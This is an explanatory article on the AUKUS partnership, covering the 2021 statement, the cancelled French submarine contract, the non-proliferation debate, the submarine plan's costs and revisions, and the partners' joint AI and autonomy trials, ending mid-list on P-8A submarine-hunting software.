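# AUKUS: the 2021 agreement, the submarine plan and the cooperation on military AI

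## The September 2021 announcement and what it committed the three governments to

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. US President Joe Biden, British Prime Minister Boris Johnson and Australian Prime Minister Scott Morrison announced it on 15 September 2021. It has two parts. Pillar I is to give Australia nuclear-powered attack submarines, which will carry only conventional weapons. Under Pillar II, the three countries develop other military technologies together, including artificial intelligence (AI) and autonomy, cyber and quantum technology. Most observers see the partnership as a response to China's growing military power in the Indo-Pacific.

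### The text of the statement

The founding document has six paragraphs and does not mention China. The official American copy is the Biden administration's *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (2021). The Australian copy, the Prime Minister of Australia's *Joint Leaders Statement on AUKUS* (2021), has the same text but is dated a day later.

The leaders committed to "a shared ambition to support Australia in acquiring nuclear-powered submarines", which is much weaker than an undertaking to sell or build them. They gave their officials 18 months to find "an optimal pathway", with the aim of putting a submarine into Australian service as early as possible. They did not name a class of submarine, a number, a builder or a delivery date until the plan of March 2023.

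The technology commitments are even less detailed. The leaders wrote that their first efforts would focus on cyber capabilities, AI, quantum technologies and "additional undersea capabilities", which is the only mention of AI in the text. They also promised to share more information and technology, integrate their defence industries and supply chains more closely, and improve interoperability, the ability of the three forces to use each other's data, software and equipment.

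In the statement, the leaders did not promise to defend one another's countries, set a budget or list any projects. Australia and the United States already had a security treaty from 1951, Britain and the United States already belonged to NATO, and AUKUS changed neither arrangement. Even so, a commentary for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, called it extraordinary that a government could make such a large decision without parliamentary or public scrutiny. Its reasoning was that the submarines would last for decades, so Australia was betting that the United States would stay committed to its defence for just as long.

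The three governments set up one steering group for the submarines and another for "advanced capabilities". According to the White House's *Readout of AUKUS Joint Steering Group Meetings* (2021), both groups first met at the Pentagon that December, five days apart. Officials later called these two strands of work Pillar I and Pillar II.

### The French contract

Australia already had a new class of submarines on order. In 2009 its government had ruled out nuclear propulsion for the successor to its diesel-electric Collins class, and in 2016 it chose the French company now called Naval Group to design the conventionally powered Attack class. The government planned twelve boats at a cost of A$50 billion. The design was awkward because Naval Group had to rework a nuclear-powered French submarine to run without a reactor.

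The project ran late and its estimated cost rose to A$90 billion, including inflation. In February 2021 Australia rejected an initial design plan as too expensive and gave the company until September to improve it. In June the head of the defence department told senators that he had considered contingency plans in case the project failed.

Canberra wanted a way out because of cost and delay, but Morrison's case for reactors was strategic. He argued that the Indo-Pacific had become more dangerous and that a nuclear-powered submarine has more endurance, speed, power, stealth and carrying capacity than a diesel-electric one. Diesel-electric boats have to come up for air regularly to recharge their batteries, which nuclear-powered boats don't need to do.

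France also builds nuclear-powered submarines, but fuel was the main difficulty with asking for the original design. French naval reactors need refuelling about every ten years, as James Acton (2021) pointed out in *Why the AUKUS Submarine Deal Is Bad for Nonproliferation*. American and British ones run for the life of the boat, about 33 years. Australia has no nuclear power industry. Its only reactor is a small research one, according to the nuclear scholar Sébastien Philippe (2021) in *The new Australia, UK, and U.S. nuclear submarine announcement*. Acton nonetheless thought the refuelling was manageable.

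The three governments negotiated without telling France. On 30 August 2021, French and Australian ministers were still publicly affirming the importance of the Attack-class programme. About two weeks later, France got a few hours' notice that it was over. Trevor Findlay (2021) wrote in *The Australia-UK-U.S. Submarine Deal* that the cancellation seemed to come only minutes before the announcement. The French foreign minister called it a "stab in the back", as Moore and von Hippel (2021) recorded in *Nuclear Subs in Australia Will Challenge the Nonproliferation Regime, and China*, and France recalled its ambassadors from Canberra and Washington. The White House later conceded that open consultation among allies could have averted the crisis. Australia had spent about A$2.4 billion on the programme when it cancelled it, and in 2022 it agreed to pay Naval Group a settlement of €555 million.

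China's government said the partnership risked "severely damaging regional peace" and accused the three countries of a "cold-war mentality". Johnson told the British parliament that AUKUS was not meant to be adversarial towards any other power. China has since pressed its objections mostly at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the inspectorate in Vienna that checks whether states are diverting nuclear material to weapons.

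### From four technologies to eight areas of work

Officials were already discussing additions to the short technology list in December 2021, and in April 2022 the leaders added four areas. They also widened "artificial intelligence" to include autonomy, meaning machines that act with little or no human guidance. The Australian defence magazine ADBR (2022) reported the new list and the first aims attached to it.

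| Area | On the list since | First stated aim |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea capabilities | September 2021 | Joint work on autonomous underwater vehicles |
| Quantum technologies | September 2021 | Positioning, navigation and timing |
| AI and autonomy | September 2021; autonomy from April 2022 | Faster and more precise decisions; defence against AI-enabled threats |
| Advanced cyber | September 2021 | Protection of critical communications and operations systems |
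| Hypersonic and counter-hypersonic weapons | April 2022 | Faster development of missiles that exceed five times the speed of sound, and of defences against them |
| Electronic warfare | April 2022 | Shared tools for operating where an enemy contests radio and radar signals |
| Innovation (supporting) | April 2022 | Quicker defence innovation in all three countries |
| Information sharing (supporting) | April 2022 | Freer exchange of information and technology |

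In their first-anniversary statement (The White House, 2022), the leaders listed the six technical areas as the joint initiatives and treated the other two as ways to speed them up.

The governments could pursue new or existing projects in each area of work. ADBR immediately noticed this uncertainty with hypersonics. The United States and Australia already had a joint missile programme, and the magazine could not tell whether AUKUS would extend it, open other American programmes to Britain and Australia, or do something else.

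### Permission to share reactor technology

Pillar I needed a legal basis before engineers from all three countries could share information about naval reactors. American law forbids the government to disclose this information without a formal agreement. Britain has had such an agreement since 1958 but may not pass on what it learns without authorisation. The three countries therefore signed the Exchange of Naval Nuclear Propulsion Information Agreement in November 2021. It took effect on 8 February 2022 and covered only information.

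A second treaty, the Agreement for Cooperation Related to Naval Nuclear Propulsion, took effect on 17 January 2025 and covers reactors, related equipment and fuel. It also contains most of the promises the three governments use to answer their critics. Australia may not enrich uranium, make nuclear fuel or reprocess spent fuel for its submarines. The United States and Britain may supply fuel only inside complete, welded power units, and they may not transfer any nuclear material until Australia and the IAEA have a special inspection arrangement in place. A separate treaty between Britain and Australia, in force since December 2025, governs their work on the future British-designed submarine (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *Agenda item 10*, 2026).

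### The non-proliferation objection

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, five countries may have nuclear weapons and every other member promises never to acquire them. Those other members must declare their nuclear material to the IAEA and let it check the accounts, a system known as safeguards. Acton and Philippe both argued within a week of the announcement that AUKUS would weaken this system. Their argument has four premises:

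1. American and British naval reactors use highly enriched uranium, which is usable in weapons.
2. Safeguards rules let a state withdraw naval fuel from normal inspection.
3. Australia would be the first state without nuclear weapons to do so.
4. Other states could cite the precedent, and the world would find it harder to punish them.

If all four hold, AUKUS makes the spread of nuclear weapons more likely even if Australia behaves perfectly. Acton wrote that he was not really worried about Australia itself.

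Power stations typically use uranium enriched to between three and five percent, while American and British submarines use fuel enriched to 93.5 percent. Philippe estimated that six to twelve Australian submarines would need three to six tons of this fuel, or about half a ton each. The IAEA uses 25 kilograms as its benchmark for one nuclear weapon, so each submarine would carry enough for about twenty weapons.

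The second premise comes from the standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s. The treaty does not forbid naval reactors, and inspectors cannot visit a submarine whose position is secret. Article 14 of the agreement therefore allows a state to take nuclear material out of ordinary safeguards for a military use that the treaty does not ban. The third premise is that no state had used Article 14 in about fifty years. Canada came fairly close when it announced a plan in 1987 for ten to twelve nuclear-powered submarines. Findlay recounts that the plan collapsed within two years, and Philippe adds that the United States stopped Britain and France from selling Canada the boats, mainly on proliferation grounds.

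Acton concentrated on the fourth premise. He argued that safeguards work by deterrence, which depends on other governments being willing to punish a cheat, and that they are less willing when punishment looks like a double standard. He gave the example of Iran. After its secret nuclear programme was discovered in 2002, the United States demanded that it abandon uranium enrichment. Iran pointed out that Japan was enriching too, few countries backed the American demand, and in 2006 the United States settled for a Security Council resolution telling Iran to "suspend" the work. A government that wanted a bomb could similarly take uranium out of inspection for a submarine programme and cite Australia as a precedent.

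To limit the damage, Acton proposed that Australia use low-enriched fuel, with French help, and that Britain and the United States publish criteria for any state that wants naval reactors outside safeguards. The partners have since adopted something close to two of his criteria, ready-made fuel from a nuclear-weapon state and limits on enrichment and reprocessing, but they did not adopt low-enriched fuel.

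### The governments' reply

The Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna's *Combined Statements of the Australia, the US, and the UK on AUKUS* (2025), a set of speeches that diplomats from the three countries gave in New York, gives the fullest official answer to the concern that the submarines' fuel could be used in weapons. Australia will receive its reactors welded shut, and they will never need refuelling. Cutting one open would be slow and conspicuous, and would leave the submarine unusable. The fuel would still need chemical processing before anyone could use it in a weapon, and Australia does not have the plants to do this and says it will not seek them.

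The sealed reactor units are a strong answer to the worry that Australia could secretly divert nuclear material. Dalton and Levite (2023), who criticise the arrangement in *AUKUS as a Nonproliferation Standard?*, agree that the units would make this exceedingly difficult while the submarines are in service. They are less satisfied with the promises about enrichment, which cover only the submarine programme and leave Australia free to build a separate fuel industry. They also note that a later government could drop its pledges as quickly as Morrison's government dropped the French contract. The 2025 treaty has since made the pledges legally binding, which partly addresses the risk of a reversal but does not extend the enrichment promises beyond the submarine programme.

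The two sides' disagreement over the second premise is partly about wording and partly about substance. The British speaker rejected the term "loophole", saying that the drafters of the safeguards agreement foresaw naval reactors and that Article 14 will not remove the fuel from IAEA oversight. But Australia's list of topics for its talks with the agency includes the point at which ordinary safeguards "re-apply", so they must lapse for some period. The important question is what will replace them during that period. The partners say the IAEA will still be able to confirm that nobody has diverted any material, but they have also committed to keeping classified reactor information from its inspectors.

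That question cannot be settled yet because Australia and the IAEA have not agreed on an arrangement. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, said in March 2023 that an effective one would be necessary (IAEA, 2023), and formal talks began that May. They were still under way in June 2026, after a further round in Australia in March, according to *Agenda item 11* (Australian Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, 2026). On 10 September 2026 a British diplomat told the agency's Board of Governors that the text would come to the Board once Australia and the IAEA's staff had agreed on it (FCDO, *UK Right of Reply on behalf of AUKUS partners IAEA September 2026*, 2026). She was responding to China, which keeps putting AUKUS on the Board's agenda. Australia cannot receive a fuelled reactor until there is an agreement.

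So the reply makes the uranium described in the first premise very hard to misuse, and it may yet answer the second premise. It does not answer the third. The British speaker observed that nuclear-weapon states send highly enriched uranium to other countries, but she named no case of its use in a submarine. The reply barely addresses the fourth premise. A demanding arrangement could in principle help with that one, since the next applicant would have a high standard to match, but the partners say they do not intend to impose a model on anyone else.

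Some evidence on the fourth premise has come in. Grossi said in October 2021 that AUKUS could set a precedent (PINA, *IAEA chief*, 2021). American officials had called the sharing of reactor technology with Australia a one-off. *The U.S. ally getting nuclear submarines with no AUKUS deal* (Dingwall, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump agreed in October 2025 to South Korea having nuclear-powered submarines, which earlier administrations had refused for fear of proliferation, and that Seoul now plans to build them by the mid-2030s. Philippe had named South Korea as a likely next applicant. But Seoul had wanted such submarines for some twenty years, and Trump presented his decision as a win for American industry, so it is hard to say how much AUKUS influenced it.

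South Korea is also an American ally, but Acton's fear was about adversaries. The nearest case among them is Iran. Its officials cited AUKUS at the United Nations to justify building a naval reactor, according to The National Interest's *Bad Precedent*. Iran had told the IAEA of its naval plans in 2018, three years before AUKUS, so the partnership gave it a better argument for something it already wanted.

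## The March 2023 submarine plan and its revisions

On 13 March 2023, after the officials' 18 months of work, Biden and the new prime ministers of Britain and Australia, Rishi Sunak and Anthony Albanese, met at a naval base in San Diego. They announced the Optimal Pathway, a phased plan for how Australia will get and run its submarines. The phases overlap because Australia had nobody trained to run a naval reactor, and its six Collins-class boats would wear out before an Australian yard could build a replacement.

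| Phase | Plan of March 2023 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and port visits | Australians join both navies and their submarine yards from 2023; more American visits from 2023 and more British ones from 2026 | Under way |
| Submarine Rotational Force-West | American and British boats operate in turns from Western Australia, from as early as 2027 | First American boat named, due in late 2027 |
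| Virginia class | The United States sells Australia three boats from the early 2030s, and up to two more if needed | All three to be used boats |
| SSN-AUKUS | First British boat in the late 2030s, first Australian-built one in the early 2040s | In detailed design |

The Virginia class is the current American attack submarine. SSN-AUKUS is a future class based on a British design and using American technology. Britain and Australia will each build SSN-AUKUS boats at home. Australia plans to have eight boats by the mid-2050s, three Virginias and five SSN-AUKUS. It also has an option on two more Virginias in case SSN-AUKUS runs late.

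The leaders committed more firmly to SSN-AUKUS than to the sale of Virginia-class submarines. In the text that the Prime Minister of Australia published, they said that Britain and Australia "will deliver" SSN-AUKUS, but that the United States "intends to sell" the Virginias, "pending Congressional approval".

### Training and the rotational force

The early phases have gone roughly to plan. In August 2024 the American submarine USS Hawaii came to HMAS Stirling, a naval base near Perth, for maintenance alongside a US Navy repair ship, and Australian sailors helped with the work. The British submarine HMS Anson underwent maintenance there in early 2026.

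From 2027 the visits are to become a standing presence, Submarine Rotational Force-West, with four American submarines and one British. The Pentagon named the first of them, USS Colorado, on 26 October 2026 (Ceder, 2026, *Pentagon announces first US submarine joining Submarine Rotational Force-West*). The submarines remain under American and British command, so they do not add to Australia's fleet. Their presence gives Australia practice in maintaining and regulating nuclear-powered submarines before it owns any, and gives the US Navy another place in the region to repair its submarines.

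### What it costs

In March 2023 the Australian government estimated that the programme would cost A$268 billion to A$368 billion over about three decades. The parliament's budget office later calculated that the upper figure included a contingency of about A$123 billion, equal to half the base estimate. Reuters' *Australia Criticizes US Congressional Budget Office Over AUKUS Comments* (2026) still gave A$368 billion as Australia's commitment in November 2026.

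Much of the early money goes into shipyards and docks. The three defence ministers listed the Australian items in a statement of 30 May 2026, printed in full in Caithness Business' *Cutting-edge underwater tech for AUKUS forces to be developed through landmark partnership* (2026): up to A$8 billion at Stirling, a first A$3.9 billion for a submarine construction yard in South Australia, and A$12 billion for a defence precinct at Henderson, near Stirling. Australia has also promised US$3 billion to the American submarine industry and A$4.6 billion to the British industry, the latter mainly to expand the Rolls-Royce plant in Derby that makes the reactors.

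### From two used boats and a new one to three used boats

Australia was originally to receive a used Virginia-class submarine in 2032, another in 2035 and a new one in 2038, according to Defense Daily's *CBO Details Downsides Of AUKUS Sub Sales*. At their May 2026 meeting in Singapore, the ministers welcomed a "proposed approach" under which all three would come from boats already in American service. They said this would simplify supply, operation and maintenance, and lower costs.

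That is plausible because the US Navy buys Virginia-class submarines in batches and changes the design between them. A boat built in the late 2030s would have needed different parts and training from two that were many years older. But Australia would have had a new boat for its full 33-year life, and it will get perhaps two thirds of that from a used one.

### What the president must certify

Congress gave its approval in December 2023, in the annual defence act, for up to three boats. A fourth or fifth would need another law. The act also attaches conditions, which the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine (Pillar 1) Project* (2026) describes for members of Congress. At least 270 days before a transfer, the president must certify to Congress that:

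- the transfer will not degrade American undersea capabilities;
- it is consistent with American foreign policy and national security interests, and furthers AUKUS;
- the United States is investing enough in building and maintaining submarines to meet its own military needs and Australia's purchase together;
- Australia has provided money and support for the extra capacity this takes;
- Australia is able to host and fully operate the boats.

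If the first boat is still due in 2032, the certificate will be due in 2031 or early 2032. The winner of the 2028 presidential election will have to sign it, so no promise by Trump or Biden can guarantee the signature.

Australia can do a lot to meet the last two conditions by spending money and training crews, but it has much less influence over the first, which depends on how many submarines the US Navy has by then.

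### The shortage of American submarines

The US Navy ordered two Virginia-class submarines a year from 2011 to 2024 and one in 2025, bringing the total to 41. Only 24 are in service, according to an Agence France-Presse figure cited in Xinhua's *美国会报告：对澳出售核潜艇有损美自身力量* (2026). Shipyards are short of workers and parts, and they are also building a new class of ballistic missile submarines that has priority. In April 2026 the Congressional Budget Office's *Challenges Facing the Navy’s and Coast Guard’s Shipbuilding Programs* (2026) reported that a submarine or a destroyer now takes nine to ten years to build.

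According to the Congressional Research Service, American yards need to finish 2.0 Virginia-class submarines a year to keep up with the navy's own plans, and 2.33 a year to also replace the ones that go to Australia. Since 2022 they have finished about 1.1 to 1.2 a year, so output has to roughly double. Even at 2.33 a year, replacing three boats would take nine years, because only a third of a boat a year would be left over for replacements.

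The US Navy's loss in the meantime can be measured in submarine-years, meaning one submarine in the fleet for one year. When the navy sells a boat at age *a*, it loses 33 − *a* submarine-years. The governments have not said how old the three boats will be, so the calculations below use two possible ages.

| Age of the used boats at sale | Original plan (two used, one new) | Plan of May 2026 (three used) |
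|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 23 + 23 + 33 = 79 | 3 × 23 = 69 |
| 15 years | 18 + 18 + 33 = 69 | 3 × 18 = 54 |

The switch to used boats gives the US Navy 10 to 15 more submarine-years and takes the same number from Australia. If the sales still take place in 2032, 2035 and 2038, the last of the boats would have left the American fleet between the mid-2050s and about 2060 even without a sale. From the first sale until then, the navy would have about two fewer boats on average, out of an attack submarine force of around fifty. That loss isn't crippling, but the navy has wanted 66 attack submarines for years and has not come close to that number.

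The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of programmes for Congress, reached a similar end date in its analysis of the navy's 2027 shipbuilding plan, published on 19 November 2026. *Navy’s 2027 shipbuilding plan would cost $54B a year, federal agency says* (Ceder, 2026) covered the cost of the whole plan. *Navy could be depleted through Australia security deal, CBO warns* (Knox, 2026) focused on the warning that supplying the boats to Australia could deplete the American fleet for "many years". The effect could last until 2060, according to Reuters. The office had made the same basic point about an earlier version of the sale, so the change to used boats did not remove its concern.

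Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, replied on television three days later. "They are wrong," he said. He argued that AUKUS was already happening and that the American production rate was "absolutely increasing".

Reuters quoted no figure from Marles for the production rate, and a rising rate is only part of an answer. If American yards speed up, the US Navy will have more submarines, but it will still have three fewer with the sale than without it. Marles's reply works only if AUKUS itself leads to boats that the yards would not otherwise have built. Australia's US$3 billion is meant to make that happen. It is less than the price of one Virginia, about US$5 billion, but it pays for suppliers, tools and workers, which are the bottleneck. The production rate will show whether the money has added enough capacity, and until it passes 2.0 boats a year, the CBO's argument is stronger.

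### The Pentagon review

The Trump administration had already asked whether the United States could spare the submarines. In June 2025 the Pentagon confirmed that it was reviewing AUKUS, as an initiative of the previous administration, to see whether it fitted the president's "America First" agenda. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, led the review under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. The Pentagon said it would assess whether American forces were ready, whether allies were doing their share, and whether the defence industry was meeting American needs. Before taking office, Colby had questioned giving up attack submarines that the United States might need in a war over Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims.

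The review took about six months rather than the 30 days first reported. Before it ended, Trump told Albanese at the White House on 20 October 2025 that the submarines were going "full steam ahead". The Pentagon finished in December and endorsed the partnership in the same words, as Defense Daily's *CRS Report Says 'Little Indication' Alternatives To AUKUS Were Examined* recorded. It said that it had found ways to strengthen AUKUS but did not publish the review, so there is no public account of how the reviewers dealt with the production figures. The move to three used boats came five months later and slightly eases the American shortage, though the ministers did not give that as a reason.

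The Congressional Research Service found little indication that anyone had compared the sale with alternatives before March 2023. It outlined one alternative, which it calls a division of labour. The United States would keep all its Virginia-class submarines and base some of the extra ones in Australia. Australia would spend the money it saved on other forces, such as long-range missiles, drones or bombers. The US Navy would not lose three boats, but Australia would have no nuclear-powered submarines of its own until the SSN-AUKUS boats arrived, or would never have any.

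### Barrow and the British boats

SSN-AUKUS depends on Britain first, because the Royal Navy is due to get its boat before Australia does. Britain builds all its submarines at one yard, which BAE Systems runs at Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England. The House of Commons Defence Committee's report *AUKUS* (28 April 2026) concluded that investment in the yard had already slipped and that more failures could delay the new class. Breaking Defense's *UK lawmaker report warns AUKUS under threat from ‘shortcomings and failings’* noted that the committee gave no reason for the slippage. But the government's ten-year plan for military purchases, due in autumn 2025, was still unpublished at the time and no longer had a firm date. The committee also criticised Starmer's government for a lack of political leadership and discussed Pillar II and Stephen Lovegrove's unpublished official review of AUKUS.

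More immediately, Britain had hardly any attack submarines ready for sea. The committee described availability as "critically low". It cited news stories that HMS Anson, reportedly the only Astute-class submarine then available, had cut short its visit to Australia because of the conflict with Iran. Britain has promised to send an Astute to Western Australia regularly from 2027 or soon after. The committee thought the Royal Navy could not sustain these visits and also guard the waters around Europe unless the government quickly improved the submarine bases at Devonport and on the Clyde.

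The same day, a government spokesperson replied that Britain was investing over £6 billion, would produce a submarine every 18 months, and would expand its attack fleet to as many as twelve. The House of Commons Defence Committee published the government's formal response on 9 July 2026. Albanese declared full confidence in the project (Greene, *Albanese confident AUKUS will go ahead despite report UK contributions ‘faltering’*).

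The 18-month target is very ambitious given Barrow's record. The first Astute entered service in 2010 and the sixth in 2025, an average of one every three years. To meet the target, Barrow would have to build a new design twice as fast, after finishing four ballistic missile submarines. A delay would also hurt Australia, whose yard is to build the same design a few years later. The two additional Virginias would be the obvious remedy, but they would come from an American fleet that is already short of submarines.

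### Whether Australia could stay out of a war

Two former prime ministers have led Australian opposition to the plan. Paul Keating, a Labor prime minister in the 1990s, argues that such submarines are useful mainly for hunting Chinese submarines near China's coast alongside the Americans, and that they would pull Australia into a war over Taiwan. Malcolm Turnbull, whose government chose the French design in 2016, argues that Australia could not operate the boats without American support, and that it may never receive them if a US president declines to sign the certificate.

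Nobody seriously disputes that Australia will depend on the United States to operate the Virginias. It will need American parts, weapons, training and technical advice, and it will not be allowed to open the reactors. Australia's Collins-class submarines already use an American combat system and American torpedoes, but a country can replace a torpedo supplier more easily than a reactor supplier.

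The United States could more easily use the threat of withdrawing support to stop Australia from using its submarines than to make Australia use them. By cutting off spare parts, it could eventually keep an Australian submarine in port. It could not send one to the Taiwan Strait, because the crew and commander would take their orders from the Australian government. An Australian prime minister who wanted to stay out of a conflict there could keep the submarines at Stirling. Australia would have to accept the risk that the United States might then withdraw its support, but it could tolerate the temporary loss of a fleet it had chosen not to use.

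The objection is stronger at two other points. First, the president has to certify that a sale serves American foreign policy, so a president could ask for assurances about Taiwan before delivery. In July 2025, with his review still open, Colby was reportedly pressing Australia and Japan to say what they would do in a war over Taiwan. Second, if American submarines in the rotational force sailed from Stirling to fight China, the base would become a target whatever Australia did with its own boats, and the government would have to decide what to do about that within a few days. This could happen from late 2027, years before Australia owns a Virginia.

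The Australian government says it made no commitment over Taiwan in return for the submarines. Marles said this in March 2023 and added that the Americans had not asked for one. After the reports about Colby, Pat Conroy, the minister for defence industry, said that the elected government of the day would decide whether to go to war and would not decide in advance.

American sceptics accept that answer and count it against the sale. The Congressional Research Service points out that a Virginia kept by the US Navy is available for a war with China, while one sold to Australia might not be. On the boats themselves, the sceptics seem to be closer to the truth than Keating, who fears that the boats will take away Australia's choice. The government's assurances do less to answer the worry about Stirling, where the submarines will be American and Australia would have to decide whether to let them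 use the base in wartime.

On 4 November 2026 an independent Australian inquiry called for an immediate end to the submarine plan, as reported by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. The inquiry judged the plan to be the riskiest and most expensive defence decision in the country's history. Marles said in October that the first boat was still on course for the early 2030s.

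## What the partners have tested in AI, autonomy, cyber and quantum

The first Pillar II trial took place in April 2023, about six weeks after the leaders announced the submarine plan. Since then the three forces have tested drones, robotic vehicles, submarine-hunting software and clocks together. They have published many details about who took part and what equipment they used, but very few measurements of how well it worked.

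Most of the AI work is part of the Resilient Autonomy and Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT) project. The governments signed the arrangement for it in 2024, after the first trials. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, said in a House of Commons written answer of 10 June 2026 that under the project the partners are to develop AI and autonomous systems jointly, make them more dependable, and improve each force's ability to work with the others' systems.

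### What sharing military AI involves

Engineers train most of the models in these trials to recognise things, using labelled examples such as thousands of pictures of tanks. They can copy a trained model to an ally's computer in seconds, but getting it to work there is harder. If British analysts label every tracked vehicle "armour" while American analysts separate tanks from troop carriers, somebody has to relabel the pictures before one model can learn from both collections. The ally's drone needs a computer that can run the model and a camera whose pictures resemble the training pictures. When the model finds a target, the report also has to reach a commander whose software can read it.

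Models also go out of date. If an enemy uses an unfamiliar vehicle, the team has to add examples of it, retrain the model and send the new version to every aircraft that runs it, ideally during the mission. The partners are building an "AI Toolbox" for training, retraining and sharing models. They had tested early versions by June 2026, according to a Ministry of Defence answer in the House of Commons.

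The main attraction of working together is more varied data, because a model often fails in conditions missing from its training. Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon's director for trusted AI and autonomy, said the partners were no longer training their systems only on American operational data, as the Australian Department of Defence (2024) reported.

Agreement on standards has come more slowly. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) urged the British government to talk to its AUKUS and NATO allies about common ways of collecting and labelling data. Neil Morphett, an engineer at Lockheed Martin's British subsidiary, had told the inquiry that Britain tended to develop its own systems and then adopt its allies' standards anyway. He wanted the allies to agree on a common design early. A British general said the three countries were already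 developing shared data and cloud standards for the P-8 patrol aircraft.

### Trials on land and in the air

| Date | Place | Task | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Upavon, England | Drones find and track military vehicles | Teams retrained models in flight and exchanged them |
| Late 2023 | South Australia | Robotic ground vehicles carry out missions under electronic and laser attack | Many missions; no success rate |
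| 2024 | United States (Project Convergence) | Drones from all three countries find targets for simulated strikes | Quicker identification; no figure |
| October 2024 | Jervis Bay and the US coast | Operators control each other's vehicles remotely | Control worked in both directions |
| July 2025 | Australia (Talisman Sabre) | Defence against a landing, undersea communication, submarine detection | First flight of the AI on an Australian P-8A; no accuracy figures |
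| Late 2025 | Australia's east coast | Over 200 people test about 30 systems | Numbers taking part |
| March 2026 | Salisbury Plain, England | Drones feed a shared command hub | Data exchange in "near real-time" |
| October 2026 | Off San Diego, California | Undersea payloads, communications and fleet software | None so far |

More than 70 people took part in a trial at Upavon in which British Ghost and Australian CT220 drones flew as a swarm. The ground vehicles included a Challenger 2 tank and an armoured vehicle from the former Eastern Bloc, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023). The teams added new targets to their AI models, retrained the models while the drones were in the air, and ran them on one another's aircraft.

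The governments called the retraining and the exchange of models world firsts, and Brookes's *AUKUS Pillar II* reports this as a claim. The governments did not publish how long the retraining took or how often the models missed a vehicle. A commander would need both figures. The retraining time matters because an update is useless if it arrives after the battle.

The next trial, TORVICE, added an opponent. Unarmed British and American robotic vehicles, standing in for self-driving missile launchers, carried out missions such as scouting a route. Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare and lasers, and interfered with their navigation and timing. The aim was to see whether the vehicles could finish their missions and stay connected, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS trials artificial intelligence in robotic vehicles* (2024). The UK government's *AUKUS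 trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration* mentions "a large number of missions" but not how many succeeded. That is the most important missing number, because TORVICE was the best test of resilience in the series.

RAAIT then moved to Project Convergence, a large US-led exercise. Several drones from each country shared the same airspace and searched for ground targets, while a joint team retrained the models and loaded them onto the aircraft. A human operator stayed in charge of the simulated strikes. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* says the technology reduced the time it takes to identify a target, but gives no figures.

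### Handing over control at sea

The AUKUS exercise series Maritime Big Play tests uncrewed and autonomous systems at sea. Its first event in Australia, Autonomous Warrior, brought hundreds of people and about 30 systems to Jervis Bay, south of Sydney, in October 2024. Operators in the United States controlled vehicles near Jervis Bay, and operators at Jervis Bay controlled vehicles off the American coast, according to an overview of the trials by the Australian Department of Defence.

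Without common software, an operator may need a separate console and training for each foreign vehicle. The Americans brought their Common Control System, which works with several types of uncrewed vehicle. The partners hope to combine it with the best parts of the British and Australian systems, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Partners Complete Successful Tests of Autonomous and Networked Systems* (2024). Naval News' *Australia, United Kingdom, United States Tout Drone Networks At Autonomous Warrior 2024* (2024) reported that the Royal Navy brought Strike Net, which connects partners' vehicles to a national command system.

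The success at Jervis Bay is good evidence that the software is compatible. It is weaker evidence of how well remote control would work in a war, because control over such distances needs a communications link that an enemy would try to jam. The partners also tested balloons that can carry communications from the stratosphere when other links fail.

Undersea vehicles are harder still to control. Radio barely travels through seawater, so operators must send commands as sound, which is slow and carries little data. At Talisman Sabre, a large exercise in Australia in July 2025, the three countries and Japan used sound to give tasks to an uncrewed undersea vehicle. Japan took part on 16 and 17 July (Japan's Ministry of Defense, *Japan’s participation in an experimental exercise on maritime autonomous systems*, 2025). Australia, operating from Jervis Bay, also transferred control of a very large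 undersea vehicle in Britain back to a British team, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2025).

Other parts of Talisman Sabre were closer to a military operation. At Shoalwater Bay in Queensland, a military headquarters directed air, land and sea vehicles running RAAIT software to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing, using simulated strikes. The Australian overview does not give the length of the delay. Elsewhere, a British-led team on the Australian ship *Guidance* practised protecting undersea infrastructure. The Royal Navy (2025) reported that the team carried out more than 17 missions with remotely operated vehicles in two weeks.

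At the Maritime Big Play of late 2025, companies adapted their equipment during the exercise instead of taking it home to fix, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026). The trial on Salisbury Plain the following March focused on the command hub, where the three countries pooled information from their drones and sensors. At an exercise off Hawaii in July 2026, the partners used an Australian relay called Rock Lobster to show that Australian and American underwater communications equipment could work together, according to the Australian Department of Defence (2026).

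On 13 September 2026, Excalibur, an experimental British undersea vehicle, launched an inert American Mk 48 torpedo at a test range in Scotland. According to Rafidiarimanda (2026), in *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, the test was meant to prove the connection between the torpedo and the vehicle. It therefore provides no evidence that such a vehicle could find and hit a ship by itself.

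Maritime Big Play moved to the waters off San Diego in October 2026. Australia had developed payloads (the equipment a vehicle carries to do its task) for its Ghost Shark and Speartooth undersea vehicles and its Bluebottle surface vessel, and it sent some of them to the exercise. The Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) lists supply caches, sea mines and aerial drones as possible payloads. The work complements the partners' first joint equipment project, announced in May.

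Two British companies addressed the communication problem in different ways. SEA demonstrated a tool that predicts how well sound will carry in a given stretch of water. DAS presented software that lets undersea vehicles divide tasks among themselves with less direction from a commander, as Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026) reported. The DAS software is closer to autonomy than the remote control used in 2024, and it would be more useful if an enemy cut the communication link.

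### How the P-8A software finds a submarine

All three countries fly the P-8, a Boeing patrol aircraft that hunts submarines. The joint software fits into the crew's work roughly as follows:

1. The crew drops a pattern of sonobuoys, floating devices that listen underwater and radio what they pick up to the aircraft.
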